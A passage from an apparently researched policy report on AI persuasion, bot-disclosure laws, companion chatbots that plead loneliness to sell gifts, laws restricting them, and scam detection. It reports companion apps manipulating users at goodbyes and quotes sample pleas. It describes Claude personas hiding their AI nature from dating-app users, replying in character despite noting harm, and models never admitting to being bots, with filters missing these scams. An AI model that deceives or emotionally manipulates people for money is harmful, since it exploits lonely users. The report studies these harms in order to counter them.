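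The proposal drew strong criticism. Sayyed (2026) argues that a non-binding policy statement can't override state law, and that the FTC would need to make a formal rule to do that. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, objecting that it rests on a misunderstanding of how state and federal consumer law fit together. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) wants it withdrawn, partly because it would make a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF says this raises a First Amendment problem, which the FTC's suggested disclaimers would make worse. The objection to judging accuracy doesn't easily apply to bot labels, since nobody has to know whether an answer is accurate to know that software wrote it. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

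Even if the FTC adopts the statement unchanged, it would give companies a weak argument against bot-disclosure laws. Those laws require companies to disclose a fact, not to change a model's answers, and the FTC itself recommends clear and conspicuous disclosure as a way to avoid deceiving people. A seller in Maine can label its chatbot and obey federal law at the same time, so the state and federal requirements don't conflict.

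The FTC's theory might even help some users of AI personas. Leo's company set its system to increase gift sales, while his user presumably thinks he is trying to be a good companion. If steering a system towards an undisclosed objective is deceptive, a hidden sales target looks like a clearer case than a hidden ideology. Sayyed complains that the FTC selectively applies its principle about disclosing objectives, and the agency could rebut this by pursuing a case like Leo's. A notice that Leo is an AI would not answer the charge of deception, because it would not disclose what the company built him to do.

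## Does knowing that it is an AI protect people?

Bot-disclosure laws assume that people will choose differently if they know they are dealing with an AI. People did so in a large experiment on sales calls, but newer experiments with labels on text have mostly found much smaller effects, except among donors, who often give less once they learn that a charity has used AI.

### A sales call in 2019

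*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) analyzes a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. These customers were curt and ended the calls sooner because they thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic than a person.

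This result doesn't quite show that disclosure protected anyone. The customers turned away because the seller was a machine, not because the offer was bad, and some of them might have been glad of the product. Avoiding machines is a good enough defence against Mira's invented aunt, but it would also deprive the children's clinic of donations that it would have spent on children.

The figure is probably a poor guide to how people who use AI every day would react. Even in 2019, the drop was smaller among customers with experience of AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots each week. The old prejudice that AI lacks empathy also looks out of date. In the Save the Children trial, participants who didn't know whether they were talking to a person rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. However, most of the newer experiments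 use text or pictures, so people may still hang up on a phone caller that identifies itself as an AI.

### Labelled arguments still persuade

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this effect by about 1 point compared with the human label and made practically no difference compared with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant.

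Of the participants who were told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed that it had, so they hadn't overlooked the label. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but its margin of error rules out a reduction in persuasion of much more than a sixth. By comparison, disclosure removed four-fifths of sales in 2019. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, so a label may protect them slightly more.

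The messages that Gallegos and colleagues tested relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can weigh regardless of who wrote them, but a plea from a grieving aunt depends on the aunt being real. The researchers expect that a label would weaken personal-sounding appeals more.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another, they thought the AI less competent but were just as willing to use its advice or share it. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A label seems to lower people's opinion of a message more reliably than it changes what they do. Knowing that AI was involved can lower people's opinion of pictures too. When McCray, Ağaoğlu and colleagues showed 817 American adults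 a set of profile pictures, the AI-generated ones got higher ratings for quality than professional photographs of the same people, but lower ratings when participants knew that AI had made them.

A warning can also reveal what an AI is trying to achieve. Salvi and colleagues tested an AI chatbot that promoted certain e-books. They warned some shoppers that it would promote products and marked those products "Sponsored" throughout. They suggest this didn't protect people better because shoppers noticed the label but didn't use it when judging the chatbot's recommendations. The label didn't help shoppers recognise the chatbot's arguments as advertising.

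In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice between two imaginary index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had less influence. Leo's company would be more honest if it told his user that it had set him up to sell gifts, but it might still sell just as many.

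### Videos that people know are fake

People might expect a label on a video to work better, because a fabricated confession is worthless as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat. Before the video, some participants read that it was a deepfake, and in the second experiment others read only that deepfakes exist. Participants then said whether they thought the person was guilty, and why.

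The table gives the share of participants who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | "Deepfakes exist" | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, fake video | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

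The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who read it before watching a fake video still relied on the video. In each experiment, roughly half of those who accepted that the video was fake used it as evidence anyway, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the result. Only about 10% to 12% reached the same verdict when sound effects hid the confession.

Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out a less worrying explanation. The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story rather than as evidence about the world. They also had nothing to lose by being wrong. Someone about to send $50 has more reason to take a warning seriously.

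*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In a deepfake video, a woman claimed to have seen a politician drive away from a crash. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. The warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. Even when a voiceover added that the witness had fraud convictions, the warning and voiceover together removed only about half of the effect.

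Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the false accusation after the warning because they had no other explanation of who hit the victim. By this reasoning, a warning that Mira does not exist should work better than a warning that her photograph is AI-generated, because the first tells the donor that there is no operation to pay for, while the second leaves the donor wondering whether a real girl is ill.

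*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that participants frequently used labels to recall whether information in a video was real. But a label on a picture may be less memorable than a warning before a video. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, which was labelled for some participants. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

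### Donors react more strongly

Labels have a larger effect on charitable appeals. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, fundraising letters stopped increasing donations once people knew that AI had written or edited them. MarketSmart describes a test on Facebook in which a note saying that AI had generated the picture reduced clicks on a charity's appeal by about 25%. In another test, people who learned that a charity had used AI to write its appeal thought the charity was less sincere and more concerned with hitting financial targets. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026) reports that people were similarly less willing to donate, and attributes this to suspicion that the charity was trying to manipulate them.

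Disclosure matters more in fundraising, perhaps because a donor has to trust whoever will spend her money, while a reader can accept an argument about student athletes without trusting its author. The effect may depend on how the appeal is told, since Chicago Booth reports that AI fundraising works better with the right narrative voice. Clicks and stated intentions are weaker evidence than gifts.

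None of these experiments shows that disclosure helps donors tell honest appeals from fraudulent ones. The appeals that researchers labelled as involving AI were for charitable causes, so the lost donations were a bad outcome, except for donors who object to AI itself.

*Donations in the digital age*, a trial by researchers at the University of Bern that compares how people respond to humans and machines, may provide better evidence on conversations. Participants will work for their money before deciding how much to give away, which is closer to real giving than sharing a bonus. The trial is due to end in February 2027.

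### People with AI companions already know

Users of companion chatbots seldom need a notice to know they are talking to software. The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* show that this knowledge can make little difference. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another's companion said it was worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, he immediately asked what was wrong. A third recognised that the platform might be trying to nudge him into chatting, but after a while he saw things from the companion's point of view. Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions.

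Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which users formed strong attachments while knowing they were talking to a chatbot. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond.

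The same reminder could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person's final message about joining a chatbot, but one case can't show how often this happens or whether a reminder would have made it more likely. They argue from related research and did not test reminders. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and find the best wording.

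There is slight evidence that knowing does protect people. In *CompanionSim* (2026), which uses synthetic data, chatbots that described themselves as AI tended to score lower for likeability, trust and human likeness. But the correlations are small, and simulated users can't become dependent on anyone. Leo's user has seen a line above every chat for three months saying that Leo is an AI, and she still bought fourteen gifts in one month, so showing the line more often seems unlikely to stop her.

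### What labels do to everything else

When some misleading content carries a label, people may assume that unlabelled content is accurate. Spearing and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. Bot-disclosure laws could have a similar effect. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of those who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If every honest company labelled its agents, more people would reasonably take a missing label to mean that a person was writing, which would make Mira's aunt more convincing.

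Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, telling participants that deepfakes exist made them less sure of the official's guilt even when the confession was real, but no more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such general warnings. A specific warning mistakenly placed on the official's real confession reduced the share of participants who relied on it from 90% to 66%. A platform's mistaken warning could likewise make people doubt a real leatherworker's tearful video.

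Distrust of a fake can spread to the material around it. The participants whom Spearing and colleagues warned about the video also had less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a finding by NIST, the American standards agency, that falsified or incomplete provenance marks make people distrust authentic content more than having no marks would.

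Leaving AI content unlabelled also has a drawback. The University of East Anglia researchers found that when charities didn't disclose their AI images, commenters tried to work out whether the pictures were real instead of discussing what the charity did. With a specific label on the charity's own pictures, viewers at least know whether they are real. Such a label also casts less doubt on other people's appeals than a poster warning the public about AI orphans.

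### Which fact would change the decision?

A notice can disclose that the speaker is an AI, that the story is invented, or where the money goes. Lawmakers have focused on disclosing that the speaker is an AI, perhaps because that fact is the easiest to state and check. A better way to choose what to disclose is to ask whether someone who believed the notice would still have the same reason to pay.

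| Example | "I am an AI" | "This story is invented" | "This is where your money goes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The orphan | Reason remains: software can collect for a real child | Reason disappears | Reason disappears: an anonymous man keeps it |
| (b) The workshop | Reason weakens: a real craftsman might use software | Reason to help Henrik disappears | Reason to help Henrik disappears: a trading company gets it |
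| (c) The companion | She already knows | She already knows | She already knows |
| (d) The charity | Reason weakens: Grace isn't answering | True only of details the agent adds | Reason remains: it goes to the clinics |

For donations, the most useful fact to disclose is probably where the money goes. This distinguishes Mira's operator from the clinic, whereas "I am an AI" is equally true of both their agents. Charities that explained they used AI to save on overheads lost fewer donations, or none, which is indirect evidence that donors care where their money goes. But nobody in these experiments told donors that a child was invented or that the fundraiser would keep the money, so the support for these notices is mainly logical.

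In sales, the buyer most needs to know that the story is false. Disclosing that "No leatherworker made this bag, and a factory will ship it" removes the reason to pay extra. A buyer told only that "you are chatting with an AI" could still believe that an old man makes the bags and uses the AI because he dislikes typing. Identifying the AI helps most in the clinic example. A donor who knows that software is answering has some reason to doubt its news about Grace's daughter, though it would be better still if the agent didn't invent news.

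A dishonest fundraiser can copy the honest notice and promise that AI leaves "more help for children". People therefore have little reason to rely on the statement about money unless it comes from someone who has checked it, such as a crowdfunding site that shows the legal name of the person it will pay. It is unclear whom people would believe. Most of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants who recognised the fake videos pointed to flaws in the picture, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. As such flaws disappear, protection will depend more on whether people trust whoever issues the warning.

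The best time for a notice depends on what it reveals. A notice that the speaker is an AI should come first, before the person has a relationship to defend. In the 2019 experiment, late disclosure reduced sales less than early disclosure did, which means it changed fewer decisions. Later, people may explain away their doubts, as they did in the week-long friendship trial.

The facts about the story and the money should appear beside the payment button, even if the person has seen them before. People forget labels or fail to apply them, and weeks may pass between a fraudster's first message and his first request. Ashraf argues that defences should focus on the decision to pay instead of on spotting fakes. He proposes testing a pause before payment and a check through a separate channel. This suits the lost-dog frauds, where one family looked up the clinic just before paying. It would do little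 for Leo's user. She can read on the payment screen that the bouquet is a picture and the company is the seller, but she buys it because she doesn't want Leo to be lonely.

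## May an AI companion ask for money by seeming lonely or hurt?

No American law clearly forbids an AI companion from seeming lonely or hurt to get money from an adult. Washington State will restrict the practice for minors from January 2027. Users of companion chatbots usually know they are talking to software, so the useful question is how a company may use the feelings its characters display. Researchers have shown that these displays keep people talking longer, but have hardly studied whether they also lead people to pay more.

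### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer ones.

They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the 1,200 replies. Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of their replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies was manipulative. Including it would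 lower the average to about 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character, as Leo does when he says he will be lonely. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back. The audit doesn't show whether developers asked for such replies or the models learned them in training.

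De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or carry on. Those who got a neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this result.

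The plea closest to Leo's had a much smaller effect. When Jessie replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", people sent 0.93 more messages on average and stayed for 42 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to object. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain them. Among those who answered this plea, 54% were polite and 21% were hostile.

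The second experiment tested only the hint of something more to say, which worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In the third, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary company's app and rated their reactions on 100-point scales. The needy plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70, and their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 62. It also made them more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued, though the average rating was only 31. The hint had none of these effects. A company concerned about its reputation might therefore drop the needy plea and keep the hint. According to a later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they notice an intent to manipulate them.

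### From attention to money

These experiments measured messages, words and seconds. Participants couldn't buy anything, so the results don't show that a needy character gets users to buy gifts. Participants had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, whereas Leo's user has talked to him every night for three months. De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt might work better in a closer relationship. But seeing a price might remind even a devoted user that she is dealing with a company.

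De Freitas has since offered a reason to expect a stronger effect on attached users. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his May 2026 working paper, which draws on attachment theory, the study of how people seek and give care in close relationships. He argues that companions comfort users but also "appear to require" care, so users can come to feel responsible for them. In one study he cites, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also lists anxious attachment and a tendency to make users protective as potentially harmful traits, but presents the links between traits and harms as hypotheses.

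People cared for machines long before chatbots. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners looked after the creature even though they knew it wasn't alive. They did this by pressing buttons, while Leo's user has to pay $10 for each bouquet.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how real apps combine affection with payment. In November 2025, the researchers used five companion apps, Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky, buying in-app currency and a subscription in each before following the steps to cancel. In-app currency makes it harder for users to see how much real money they are spending. They could spend it on extra AI-generated content and, in some apps, on items for the character. Replika showed the character's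 avatar behind the subscription screen, and the avatar looked pleased when the user bought something for it. When a user clicked to see the character's "memories" in Paradot, the app showed an offer to upgrade instead.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied that it would "miss you deeply", and the characters in Replika and Linky asked why. These were single messages to new accounts, so they don't show how often such replies occur. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as manipulation, for example when a character thanked the user for a purchase.

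Other studies suggest that payment pressure takes several forms. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that participants ran into limits on how much they could talk to their companions, which gives a company an obvious moment to sell more conversation. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, include coercive monetisation in their classification of manipulative chatbot designs. Every element of Leo's request therefore exists in real products. But no one appears to have counted how often characters ask for gifts, or run a trial comparing sales with and without a sad message.

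### Washington's ban protects minors

Washington's new law comes closest to describing what Leo does. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), treats adults and minors differently.

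The operator must disclose to users of every age that the chatbot isn't human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. The section on manipulation applies only "if the operator knows" that a user is under 18, or if the chatbot is directed to minors. In those cases, the operator must take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user.

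Two of the law's eight examples of such techniques are most relevant here. One is simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete an account. The other is soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the AI companion". Summaries that mention these bans without the opening condition make the law sound much broader than it is.

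The wording of these two examples doesn't clearly cover a character that complains of loneliness in the middle of a conversation rather than at a goodbye, or one that asks for a present to cheer itself up without saying that the relationship depends on it. A court could still count either behavior as a manipulative technique because the eight examples are not a complete list, but the operator could dispute that.

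The law has a larger gap around age, because an operator that has never asked how old its users are can say that it didn't know. The alternative test, whether a chatbot is "directed to minors", might cover an app full of school characters, but the law doesn't define that phrase or authorise an agency to clarify it (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

Any violation of the new law automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and injured users can sue. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, a user can seek an injunction and actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap. The Act compensates people for injury to their business or property, not for distress. A teenager who paid for gifts therefore has a clearer claim than one who was made miserable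 by a character but spent nothing.

### Other states and China

Neither New York's nor California's AI companion law restricts a lonely character's requests for gifts. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular notices that the companion isn't human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention protocol, and a notice when a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Operators must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

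California nearly went further, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill to restrict minors' use of companions, arguing that banning such tools would not prepare young people for a future full of AI (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). Washington's approach partly avoids this objection because it lets teenagers keep using companions while removing some of the pressure companions put on them.

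Oregon's SB 1546, which also takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. That wording could cover a character that says it is lonely without the user, even if the user isn't trying to leave. The rule applies when the operator "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, so a company couldn't safely ignore someone who keeps mentioning her homework. But as Gluck explains, Oregon defines companions more narrowly than California and Washington do. The definition covers only software that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a personal dialogue. All three states let private individuals sue.

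More states are likely to follow. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Idaho's legislature has passed a chatbot bill and describes many of the new bills as attempts "to regulate loneliness".

China's rules go further because they also protect adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service. Providers have duties concerning emotional dependency and addiction, and the rules give minors and elderly people extra protection. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that a service may not generate content for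 minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses.

The draft China published in December 2025 was more specific about pressure. It prohibited providers from using "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions, which fairly describes a character begging for a paid gift. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as markedly expanding Chinese AI regulation from controlling content to preventing psychological harm. The broad wording gives regulators plenty of discretion but would make it hard for companies to tell in advance which requests are allowed.

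| Law | In force | Limits on displayed feelings or requests for gifts | Whom the limits protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | None | – |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None | – |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Duties on emotional dependency and addiction | All users, with extra protection for minors and elderly people |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | No simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors |
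| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | No simulated distress at a goodbye, and no gifts framed as necessary to the relationship | Known minors and users of chatbots directed to minors |

### Should the ban cover adults?

An adult can object that the law should not protect her from a story she chose. She knows that Leo is software, and she can see the price. People pay to cry at films, and some users may want a companion that says it misses them because one that never did would be dull. Companions can also do some good. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) strongly criticizes the industry but acknowledges research suggesting that companions offer cheap emotional support and relieve loneliness.

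Free speech is a related concern. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that interactive fiction has the same protection as books. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, early in a lawsuit against Character.ai, that they do. A request to buy something looks more like advertising than fiction, but the company could argue, following the reasoning of *Riley*, that the request is inseparable from the fiction around it.

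Vague wording would cause more trouble in a law for adults. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warn businesses about the "ambiguous and undefined terms" in Washington's law. For instance, a company has to guess how much praise is "excessive". According to Mondaq, long relationships carry a particular risk because a chatbot may come close to a forbidden technique many times. Washington's list of forbidden techniques also includes mimicking a romantic partnership, and extending that ban to adults would outlaw what many of them subscribe for.

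The case for protecting adults is that they can also become dependent on a companion, since turning 18 doesn't make a lonely person less attached. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford responded to a case in which the victim was an adult. He argued that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable, and feared that lawmakers would focus on checking ages and leave adults with little protection. Muldoon and Parke describe such products as exploiting loneliness and turning intimacy into a commodity. Their criticism applies especially to a company that knows from three months of conversations how lonely a customer is, and charges her to relieve the sadness its own software displays.

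The farewell experiments also weaken the argument from choice. Of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. But sending a few more polite messages is very different from buying something. People who received the needy plea sent less than one further message on average, so most of them probably left without answering.

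Companies might drop needy pleas even without a law against them, since such pleas made people want to stop using the companion. This is less likely where the software learns from gift sales, because a sale shows up immediately, while a disgusted customer may not leave for months. The most attached users, who are worth the most to the company, may also be the least likely to leave.

A narrow rule for adults would avoid most of these objections. It could bar companies from letting a character link its own loneliness, hurt or need to a payment. Writers could still create lonely characters, adults could still have romantic ones, and anyone who enjoyed giving presents could buy them from a menu. Enforcers could check the chat log for whether the character displayed a need and asked for money, without deciding how much affection is too much. The rule would still limit what an adult may choose,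 and a state would struggle to defend it in court without evidence that such pleas make people spend more, which the companies' own sales tests could supply.

Rauh and colleagues propose a European version. They want lawmakers to use the Digital Fairness Act to extend the list of unfair practices to companion apps. They also want lawmakers to classify AI services that form relationships as high-risk under the AI Act, which would bring stricter duties. This classification would cover far more than requests for money.

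### Leo's bouquet

Leo's 34-year-old user gets little help from the American companion laws. The company has told her that Leo is an AI, and the limits in Washington and Oregon don't apply to adults. She could still argue that the plea was unfair under Washington's general ban on unfair practices. She could cite the state's new companion law as evidence that the legislature regards the tactic as manipulative, but the company would answer that the legislature considered the tactic and restricted it only for minors. In the EU, she would have to rely on the general rules against aggressive practices and manipulative AI, and it is unsettled how those apply to Leo.

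If she is 15 and lives in Washington, she will have a strong case from January 2027, provided the company knows her age or aims the app at minors. When she types goodnight, Leo says he will be lonely, which matches the law's description of simulated loneliness almost exactly. The ban on soliciting gifts applies less clearly, because the company could argue that Leo asked for a bouquet to feel better, not to keep the relationship going.

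The company couldn't defend itself by saying that no employee wrote the sentence, because its duty is to take reasonable measures to prevent such messages. A system that keeps whichever wordings sell the most gifts does roughly the opposite. The teenager could claim back the $140 she spent in a month, and a court could raise the award to as much as $420. Few families would sue over that amount, but the attorney general could bring a single case covering every teenager who received the same plea.

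## Which technical measures can stop the appeal or the payment?

Companion and bot-disclosure laws work only if companies obey them. Technical measures can also work against people who ignore the law, by warning their targets, delaying payments or preventing AI models from writing their messages. None of these measures is reliable alone. Software that reads whole conversations has done best in tests, but it would also flag many honest appeals, so it is better suited to warning people than to blocking messages.

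### What AI developers can refuse and ban

The big AI developers forbid fraud in their usage policies and train their models to refuse requests that look fraudulent. Requests for sympathy appeals often don't look fraudulent, because a novelist or an honest companion app might also ask a model to play a grieving aunt. Training a model to admit that it is an AI would be a narrower safeguard, but Gressel and colleagues found that a simple instruction could override it. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to play the false friend from their week-long trial, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. All three models are now old, but newer ones have also kept up a false identity.

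Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest documented case of AI agents holding long conversations with strangers for money. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and had to buy more with in-app coins. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, and hired real people to make occasional video calls.

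Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example after a user disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character.

Developers therefore also look for suspicious accounts and close them. They can see patterns that don't show in a single chat, such as one customer running thousands of personas, and other companies can tip them off. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network it banned in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network, probably also in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency called Klub Romantis. Its adverts led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Staff using ChatGPT then pressed the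 men on Telegram to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' messages suggest they took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Neither company reports how much money its bans saved. Someone who loses an account can open another or switch models. The dating-app studio bought access through resellers that helped it rotate accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several models.

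Bans don't stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer has no account to close, can't see what the model writes, and can't stop someone from training it not to refuse. OpenAI found evidence that a Chinese propaganda campaign ran models locally, and a fraudster could do the same. Running a large model takes hardware and skill, though. The dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers when it could have downloaded a free model, so bans probably hinder operators somewhat. They would hinder Mira's operator less, because he needs only one agent.

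### Why filters miss a friendly message

Many developers add a content filter, which checks each message for content such as harassment or crime. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, on 250 romance-baiting dialogues. A model wrote the dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and experts on these scams checked 40% of them. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

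The paper reports that the filters correctly detected 0.0% of the dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%, but the researchers counted all of these as false positives because the filters had objected to something harmless. For example, one filter flagged "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

The result is less surprising given that OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language and that the romance-baiting dialogues covered only the stages before anyone asks for money. Those two filters also missed every tax scam and online-shopping scam in the test. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of the tax scams, which used threats and urgent demands. The test shows that these filters are unsuited to this fraud, but a different tool might work.

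A filter that checks messages one at a time would have difficulty detecting the scam even after the request for money. Suppose Mira's aunt writes on Monday that the hospital has set a date, on Wednesday that it wants a deposit, and on Friday that the donation page is down and cryptocurrency would be quicker. A real aunt might send any one of these messages, but the sequence is suspicious, especially if she said the week before that the hospital had already been paid.

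Adnan, Manjunath and Khare built a detector for such sequences, described in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026). After the first three messages, one part of the system summarises the conversation, including who the sender claims and appears to be. Another part uses the summary and the latest messages to assess whether a scam is developing. The system updates the summary every five messages if it detects no threat, and every two if the threat is high.

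They tested it on 278 conversations, of which 128 were scams, and on 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 messages:

| What the detector reads | Scams caught among the 128 | Romance frauds caught among the 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| A running summary and recent messages | 98.4% | 100% |

In half of the romance frauds, the full system raised its first alarm by the sixth message, long before any request for money. But the romance collection contains no honest conversations, so a detector that flagged every affectionate stranger would also have caught all 83. The eight kinds of scam in the larger test also don't include charity appeals or failing shops. Adnan and colleagues ran the system on open-weight models, which help swindlers avoid bans but also let a company check private chats on its own computers.

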